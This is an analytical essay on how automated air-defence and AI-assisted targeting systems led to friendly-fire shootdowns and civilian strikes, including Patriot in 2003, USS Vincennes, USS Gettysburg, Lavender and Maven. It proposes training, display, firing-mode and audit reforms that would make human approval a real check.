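When the US Army invaded Iraq in March 2003, its air-defence crews had learned to trust their missile system and had little practice at catching its mistakes. Within two weeks they had shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. US Navy cruisers made comparable mistakes in 1988 and 2024. In the 1988 case, the ship's computer tracked the aircraft's movements correctly but the crew misreported them, so crews have to prepare for their own errors as well as the machine's.

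### Patriot's firing modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automation. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with the system since the late 1970s.

In semi-automatic mode (an approval design), the computer tracks and classifies each contact but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (a veto design), it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

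Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little else to hit at that altitude, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to take part in every step. The Army was proud of the system after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley described the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators said the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

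### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings.

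The battery sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence without asking anyone else. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The computer used very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The crew had few ways to check the computer's classification. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The crew could send the encrypted IFF challenge, Mode 4, but didn't have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted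 version that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew.

If the crew had waited, the aircraft would probably have survived, because the system would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training hadn't concentrated on spotting false alarms.

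The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", which FlightGlobal (2004) calls "autonomous mode". Here the word means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that the computer fired by itself. In the British account, people decided to launch. They had five times as long as the pilot in the drone scene has, and they still accepted the machine's mistake.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

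After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before firing but also wanted to keep automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so they put the launchers on standby. The computer could then prepare an engagement but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches if an operator approves |
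| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

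The director had approved a shot without knowing it, because the order to ready the launchers was also the order to fire. That bad arrangement caused the launch, whatever the director could have done afterwards. Once the launchers were ready, the only remaining check was to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought that was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

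Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter before the pilot fired. The pilot chose the target rather than accepting a computer's plan, but still got it wrong because, like the Patriot crews, the pilot lacked a reliable way to tell friend from enemy.

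### Four thousand friendly flights per missile

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. By Hawley's count, though, 2 of the system's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky with 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

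A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF challenge and that missiles never answer. A contact that stays silent is then 100 times as likely to be a missile as it was before the challenge, but if friendly flights outnumber missiles by 4,000 to 1, the odds are still 40 to 1 that it's friendly. The flight path has to supply the rest of the evidence:

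- If every missile fits the computer's criteria but only 1 friendly flight in 1,000 does, the silent contact is 25 times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft.
- If the criteria are so broad that 1 friendly flight in 20 fits them, it is still twice as likely to be friendly.

The percentages are invented, and the ratio of flights to missiles is only a proxy for what one battery sees at one moment. But a crew that has trained mainly against real attacks will expect a much higher proportion of missiles.

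The Tornado's lack of an IFF reply also counted twice. Patriot's software had already used it as one of the signs of a hostile missile when it produced the classification on the crew's screen. To the crew, the missing reply then felt like confirmation of that classification.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 a.m. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's radar picked up the airliner almost at once. At 10:24 the captain authorised two missiles, which destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

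Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. Aegis, the system that combines the ship's radar, computers and weapons, recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. But crew members in the combat information centre, the room where they direct combat, reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and speeding up.

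The F-14 report began when an operator saw a military IFF code, which probably came from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought that once the airliner had been reported as an F-14, some of the crew unconsciously interpreted later readings to fit that report. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The ship broadcast warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and the airliner looked more hostile because it didn't answer.

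The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle. Someone suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The crew could have settled the argument about whether it was diving by checking its altitude, but the large displays didn't show it. A crew member had to read the altitude from a small screen and compare two readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

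*Machine Failing* (2024) presents Vincennes as evidence that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. The altitude display supports that view. But the correct data was on board, several people were in a position to read it, and the captain acted on a spoken report that contradicted it. An approval design assumes that a person will improve on the machine's output, but in this case the crew introduced an error that was not in the data.

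This doesn't mean Aegis should have made the decision. The system had the correct altitude, but it hadn't identified the contact as an airliner. Software programmed to fire on any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings would also have shot down the airliner.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts when they fought the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

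On the night of 21 December the carrier launched strikes on Yemen. Gettysburg hadn't taken part in the planning, and its crew didn't fully understand when the aircraft would come back or by what route. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the jets returned, nearly every means of recognising them was failing:

- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night.
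- The ship's IFF was faulty. One account, cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), has the identification systems breaking down 11 times a day on average.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.
- The radar on the E-2D, the group's airborne early-warning aircraft, had a fault.

The watch in the combat information centre was also changing over, and the new team didn't know that the IFF had failed. Some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s heading for the carrier appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

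Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline from the Navy's investigation. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, early on 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two jets. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

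On the carrier, a military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had been treating as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the cruiser to hold fire but did not do so for almost five minutes.

The decision to shoot belonged to Gettysburg's captain, and the investigators called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Washington Times (2025) quotes their finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the new watch team that the aircraft were friendly. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigators also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond the captain's control, had narrowed the options. Press accounts of the investigation don't say how many seconds the captain had, so nobody outside the Navy can judge how much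 of the failure was due to lack of time.

The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the faults it describes. It seems fairer to say that the faults left the contacts unlabelled and people then labelled them incorrectly.

| Shootdown | What the system showed | Who decided | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The battery's crew | About 1 minute |
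| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The battalion's tactical director, unintentionally | None before launch |
| Airliner, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The ship's captain | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| F/A-18, 2024 | An unknown contact | The ship's captain | Not published |

The crew with the most time to decide, among those whose decision time is known, made the deadliest mistake. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look at evidence that could change the decision.

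### Training on the machine's errors

Before the war, Patriot training focused mostly on certifying people to join a crew. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for "rote drills", in which crews learned to carry out procedures quickly and correctly. Crews trained only this way know how to respond when a missile symbol appears, but have never practised judging whether the symbol represents a real missile.

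Hawley wants training built on hard cases that stretch a crew's understanding of the system. The shootdowns supply several. Instructors could give a crew:

- a friendly jet with a dead IFF, descending towards the battery
- a missile track produced by interference, with no missile behind it
- a correct altitude on the screen and a colleague who keeps calling out the wrong one
- a change of watch in which the outgoing team forgets to mention a failed sensor

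The crew should also face real attacks in the same session, or they will learn that the safe answer is always to hold fire. Instructors should score correct holds as carefully as correct shots, because scoring only missiles destroyed and seconds taken rewards the habits that killed the Tornado's crew.

Crews need frequent practice because they rarely have to intervene. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods, and equally poor at stepping in suddenly when it fails. The automation bias experiments suggest the same. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to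 supervise a complex automated system reliably.

If Hawley is right, training can't make up for a design that gives the crew nothing to do until the last minute. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* lists two recommendations the Army Research Laboratory made after the shootdowns, which were to build more expert crews and to rethink the automation so that operators had effective control. Doing only the first would be cheaper, but the better-trained crew would still have only an all-or-nothing switch.

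### Identification that doesn't share a fault

A second source of identification is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The British inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a factor in the Tornado's loss, but loading them might not have saved it. A failed power supply could have disabled both modes, and there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF challenge during the mission.

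A link to a unit that had followed the Tornado home would have been much more independent, because it didn't rely on anything inside the aircraft. The same is true of a return corridor, which is an agreed route and height at which crews assume that a contact is friendly unless it does something hostile. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors. An enemy who discovers one can use it, so planners have to change the routes and tell every battery. The Tornado had followed the published procedure for returning to base, but whoever wrote it hadn't taken account of where the Patriots were.

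The best check for a false missile track is a different kind of sensor. Satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch, so a track without a launch warning is suspect, although the warning may arrive late for a short-range missile.

Crews also need to know which of their sources are working. "Unknown" should mean that a contact has failed to identify itself, but on Gettysburg the screen also used the word when the ship couldn't receive its reply. Designers could add a label such as "NO IFF CHECK" beside the symbol of every unknown contact while the IFF is down. At every handover, the outgoing watch should name each failed sensor aloud, and the incoming watch should repeat the list before taking over.

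A simpler lesson from Vincennes is that the main screen should show altitude and an up or down arrow beside each contact the captain might fire at, so that anyone in the room can see when a spoken report is wrong.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Tornado's crew didn't know their IFF was broken, so they couldn't use the procedures for flying with a broken one.

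### Changing the firing mode

The launcher rule that led to the F/A-18's loss was an attempt to add human approval to an automatic system in the middle of a war. Ships that can switch their guns to automatic fire need clear rules about when to do so. Patriot battalions needed similar rules for their launchers, but instead they had a safety catch that people also had to release for ordinary preparation.

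Readiness and permission to fire should be separate settings. A launcher returned to ready should stay on hold until someone gives a separate order permitting it to fire, worded so that it can't be mistaken for the order to get ready. The battalion's screen should show every battery's firing mode, because the tactical director was giving orders to crews without having their mode in mind.

If a change of mode would cause an immediate launch, the system should display a warning first. A line such as "1 TRACK WILL BE ENGAGED" beside the switch would have shown the crew that the order was about to cause a launch. Confirming the order might take 3 seconds. That delay matters against a ballistic missile, so commanders could waive the step once another sensor had confirmed an attack.

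Commanders should also decide beforehand who may select automatic mode, against which kinds of target and for how long. The time limit matters because a battery that switches to automatic during a missile attack may still be in automatic an hour later, when only friendly aircraft are in the sky.

Commanders can overcorrect. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often don't leave enough time to get permission. Patriot didn't fire again during the invasion, so the new rule prevented further mistakes, but it was never tested against an attack because no more ballistic missiles came.

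### Permission to hold fire

Firing early may leave time for a second shot if the first one misses, but the crew gives up whatever they would have seen in the next few seconds. A display could make this trade-off visible by counting down to the last moment at which an interceptor would still work. Suppose that moment comes 40 seconds into the minute the Tornado crew had. They could watch the track for 30 seconds, see whether its path changed, and still have 10 seconds to fire.

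A battery that believes an anti-radiation missile is coming may also be able to switch off its radar, which removes the signal the missile is following. This doesn't defeat missiles that have stored the radar's location, and it leaves nearby troops without cover. But if the supposed missile is actually a Tornado, both the aircrew and the battery's crew survive.

Holding fire can also lose a ship. The group Gettysburg was defending had come under real missile attack that same night, and a captain who waits for certainty about every unknown contact will eventually wait too long. Commanders should therefore tie permission to hold fire to conditions the crew can recognise, rather than just telling them to be careful. A tired watch can follow an order such as "If our aircraft are landing and the IFF is down, don't fire on an unknown contact without a second source."

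Crews also have to believe that their commanders will back them. The Army taught its crews to trust Patriot, then considered reprimanding an officer for failing to stop it. An officer in that position could conclude that the crew will be blamed whatever happens, which doesn't help the officer decide what to do.

Junior crew members also need permission to speak up. The Navy blames the shootdown partly on a "lack of forceful backup", its term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). On Vincennes, someone did warn of a possible airliner, but it changed nothing. Suggestions are easy to miss in a noisy room, so the crew needs an agreed word that triggers a response.

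The Navy already has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet". On Gettysburg, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. A stronger rule would let anyone on the watch team say the word and block the next launch until the captain deliberately overrode it. Someone a few feet from the captain might have protected the second jet, but an order that had to travel up to the carrier and back was unlikely to, because the two missiles left within about a minute of each other.

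### What the services changed

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, put situations like the 2003 shootdowns into its training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, it hadn't made training substantially longer, and people still left crew jobs before they had mastered them. In operational tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. These test results are the most direct evidence available on whether the changes worked, but they come from one expert's summary rather than a published error rate.

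The Defense Science Board expected the Medium Extended Air Defense System to replace Patriot's components by about 2015 and give crews a much fuller picture of the sky, but the United States later decided not to buy it. When Britain published its inquiry's recommendations in 2004, it was still carrying them out.

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy began a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied how teams in combat information centres share information and tested better displays and training for them. Gettysburg's crew still had to fight without a shared picture 36 years later. Some of the same weaknesses remained, though one shootdown doesn't show that the research failed, since Navy ships had handled a great many Houthi attacks by then.

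The Navy's response to Gettysburg has been quicker and more technical. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had found that the IFF problem affected other ships. Its surface-warfare training organisation started 15 initiatives. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for incorporating the lessons of such accidents into future training, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

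A senior Navy official told reporters that the service couldn't be fully confident it had dealt with everything that might go wrong. The software repairs are easier to verify than the training, because engineers can count how often the IFF fails before and after them. To verify the training, the Navy would have to send crews false tracks and silent friendly aircraft in exercises they hadn't rehearsed, and publish how many they fired on.

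## Keeping approval a real check when there are hundreds of targets

The air-defence crews had to judge a single contact within minutes. Officers who approve targets for a bombing campaign can take longer over each one, because a target such as a naval base will still be there tomorrow, but they may have hundreds to get through in a day.

The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten review teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target.

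These figures count strikes, and planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Even with the full 48 hours, ten teams would have had 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The pace eased after the first day, but the total still reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. That is about 430 a day, which would give ten teams 33 minutes per target.

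If a proper check takes longer than the time available for each target, the commander can delay some strikes, find more reviewers or let the checks get shorter. Shorter checks require no delays or extra reviewers that day, and they can happen without anyone ordering them.

### What a proper check takes

The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns each record to a particular office, which must keep it current. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report syndicated in the Philadelphia Inquirer, staff then nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it.

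The times in this table are invented, but the steps are ones that a careful reviewer would want to take for a fixed site:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the record and find out how old the evidence is | 3 |
| Compare a recent satellite image with an older one | 12 |
| Search the no-strike list (places that forces must not attack), public maps and business listings | 5 |
| Estimate who will be in and around the building at the planned time | 10 |
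| Weigh the military gain against the expected civilian harm, with a lawyer | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** |

At 40 minutes each, 1,000 targets take 667 hours, or 28 teams working for 24 hours. A team with only 14 minutes per target could read the record and talk to the lawyer, which together take 13 minutes. It would have to skip the image comparison, the search and the estimate of who is there, which are the only steps that go beyond the record. The team would then mostly be checking that the paperwork was in order.

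Errors are also rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them. If 1 target in 100 is wrong, someone who checks 12 in a shift will see a wrong one about once every eight shifts.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known claims about bulk approval come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Lavender is an AI system that marks people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and so as potential bombing targets. Intelligence sources said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people.

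According to a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams as "B.", described verifying a target "for just a few seconds".

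The Israeli military replied that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). That doesn't contradict the claim about time, because a person can make every decision and spend 20 seconds on each. The military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI. The allegation about time is serious, but the 20-second figure comes from the anonymous testimony of people who say they did the work. It isn't a measured average, and no public inquiry seems to have tested it.

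At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 40 minutes each, they would take more than 3,000 shifts. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, which would mean 3,700 wrong names on a list of that size. More time wouldn't have helped much if reviewers had still only confirmed that the target was male, because that check catches women on the list but not men whom the software has wrongly marked as militants.

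Abraham also cites a 2021 book that describes a "human bottleneck" in approving targets. The commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 published it under a pen name. Anyone who sees the reviewer mainly as a bottleneck will want faster approvals and will probably count a 20-second check as progress.

### Maven and the school in Minab

In Iran, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarise documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI tools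 could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported at least 175.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by about 2016, and that it had its own entrances. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The New York Times (2026) also found a painted sports field and blue and pink walls in the images. The Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command, according to people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings.

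Much of what the public has heard about the strike comes from officials who would not give their names:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The school had been separate from the base for about ten years | Satellite images |
| US forces used Maven to help choose targets in the campaign | US officials speaking on the record |
| US forces fired the missiles | Unnamed officials, a UN mission, and video of a Tomahawk missile hitting a building nearby |
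| US records still labelled the school as military | Unnamed people who knew the preliminary findings |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets | Press accounts of what investigators found |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | A Bloomberg report |
| One person was left in Central Command's civilian-harm team | Press reports, which the command denies |

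The United States is almost certainly responsible, since the different kinds of evidence agree and few other countries have Tomahawks. The claims lower in the table may well be true, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed them.

O'Connor summarises the reported causes as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. "Ignored" may be unfair to the reviewers. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody ever saw the 2019 note because the intelligence systems weren't connected. Somebody was still responsible for connecting them.

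The account of the third cause comes mainly from Bloomberg's investigation, as summarised in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to cut the vetting of target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. The civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of its staff reviewed the site. According to TribLIVE, a Central Command spokesman denied that only one person was doing this work but gave no other number.

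Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This doesn't prove the earlier version was defective. But if both accounts are accurate, nobody was checking the old records, because the staff thought the software was doing it and Palantir thought the staff were.

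Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, blame humans rather than AI. They say the compound had probably been on a target list that the US had built over decades, and that analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school. A simple internet search might have found the school. A former senior defence official likewise told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a list.

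That explanation is compatible with over-reliance on AI. People could have made the original mistake years ago, and Maven could have copied it into a recommendation that a hurried reviewer trusted. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies current military tasks can make such errors happen faster.

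The Pentagon's findings would settle much of this. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers were holding it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 26 November, so the public doesn't know who approved the target, what that person saw or how long the review took. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had probably made the final call (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

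Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics are worried about more than weapons that select their own targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, likewise told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. These critics are probably right about the lack of time, but slower approval might not have saved the school.

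### Why another signature doesn't correct an old record

Suppose 10 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong. Four have a fault visible in the file, such as coordinates in an empty field. The other six have an outdated label, like the school's. Five people review the list in turn, and each independently catches 60 percent of the visible faults. The chance that all five miss a given visible fault is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, so they will almost certainly catch all four.

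All six outdated targets get through because all five reviewers read the same label, and adding five more reviewers would not change that. One reviewer with a fresh satellite image, who catches 60 percent of both kinds of error, would let through four bad targets on average, two fewer than the five reviewers without the image.

Extra signatures can even make the error harder to see. To a commander, a lawyer's approval looks like more evidence that the building is military, but the lawyer relied on the same database. The crew that shot down the Tornado similarly mistook the missing IFF reply for additional evidence.

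US reviewers who noticed something odd about a target would pass it to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's account suggests that this check was flawed because it depended on someone already suspecting a change, and people with only the old information had little reason to suspect one. The comparison could have revealed the change at Minab, but it is unclear whether anyone ran it.

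The last person to approve such a target may well become the moral crumple zone, because the log includes that person's name but not the office that left the record unchanged for years.

### Capping approvals

A cap limits how many targets one reviewer may approve in a shift. If each check takes 40 minutes, the cap would be 12 targets per eight-hour shift. Ten teams working around the clock could then approve 360 targets a day, and 640 of the first 1,000 would have to wait.

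Waiting is a military disadvantage because surprise helps most in the opening hours of a war. Aircraft and missile launchers that survive the first day may move or fire on the second. But the cap needn't delay many strikes if the reviewers start early. One team working around the clock could complete the full checks on 1,000 fixed targets in the 30 days before the war. In the last 48 hours, reviewers would repeat only the image comparison. At 12 minutes per target, that would take 200 team-hours, which five teams could complete in time.

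Late additions would upset this plan. One person familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that hundreds of locations were added to the list in the weeks before the attack. Such additions would need extra reviewers or a later strike date. A mobile launcher that may fire within the hour needs a separate, faster process with its own staff, so that urgent cases don't use up the review time meant for other targets.

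Someone other than the commander who wants the strikes should set the cap before the war. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. A commander in that position can easily find a reason to raise the cap. A cap alone doesn't improve each check, because a reviewer can spend 20 seconds on a target and wait out the remaining 39 minutes.

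### Expiry dates on intelligence

An expiry date makes a target record unusable after a set period unless an analyst confirms it with new evidence. If records had expired every year, the Minab compound's record would have needed renewal about nine times between 2017, when the play area became visible, and the strike.

If a database had 10,000 records and each took 40 minutes to renew, renewing them all once a year would take about 6,700 hours, or the work of four full-time analysts. Renewing them every 90 days would take 16 analysts. Either is a small staff for a country planning thousands of strikes, though this assumes that a recent image exists and that clouds don't cover the site.

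The approval screen should plainly show the date of the evidence, such as "LAST IMAGE COMPARED: 2013". It must not use the date the file was last edited, because an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake would then make a ten-year-old photograph look new. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and an old date gives them a specific reason to do so.

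A commander will sometimes want to strike a target whose record has lapsed. An override with a name and a written reason would allow this, but the number of overrides needs watching because they could become routine during a busy week.

A hospital, by contrast, should stay on the no-strike list even if nobody has had time to renew its entry. A former official told TribLIVE that the Pentagon's list was known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Hegseth cut the office responsible. If so, new schools and clinics would be missing from the list, and finding no match would be weak evidence that a site isn't protected.

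### A second source with its own evidence

Several sources could have corrected the record on the Minab compound: commercial satellite images, the analyst's 2019 note and, according to a Reuters report that Albergotti cites, Iranian business listings. Palantir's new function could help, but if it checks only the database that contains the error, it will find a wrong label only where another entry contradicts that label.

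Software could search public maps and listings in seconds for schools and clinics near every target, and send only the flagged targets to a person. If it flagged 15 percent of 1,000 targets and each took another 40 minutes to review, the extra work would total 100 hours, or just over four teams for one day. The share of targets flagged would be much higher in a crowded city, because many military buildings there are near a school.

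A match should make someone look again but should not automatically rule out the strike, since an enemy who learned of the rule could invent a school to protect a missile store. The software also should not be able to clear a target by itself. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions are probably better, but the figures are a reason to use such software to raise doubts about targets.

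### Auditing the approvals

A rejection rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If reviewers approve 998 of 1,000 targets, the list may be excellent, or nobody may be reading it. A rejection quota would make things worse, because reviewers would reject a few sound targets to meet it. The auditor needs to know how many of the approved targets were wrong.

A headquarters can test whether approval is a real check by giving a random sample of approved targets to a separate team with fresh images and plenty of time. If 2 percent of approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance. At 40 minutes per target, the larger sample takes 100 hours of skilled analysts' time away from the main queue, so a busy headquarters will be tempted to skip the test.

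The other way is to plant bad targets and measure what share of them the approver rejects, as in the simulator tests. The auditor should do this in rehearsals, because a bad target planted in a live list could end up with a missile aimed at it. The auditor should also record how long each approval took.

Audits need to continue during a war because the target list changes. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted. When the obvious targets are gone, new nominations will probably rest on weaker evidence, and they will go to reviewers who have spent months approving good ones.

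Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after a strike, since without that check a military can't tell whether its tools are helping. The check has to cover whether the target was the right one, because an assessment that measured only whether the missile hit the planned building would have recorded Minab as a success. The school there was hit within hours of the war's start, before any review of results could have changed the target list, so the first audit of the list has to take place before the strikes begin.
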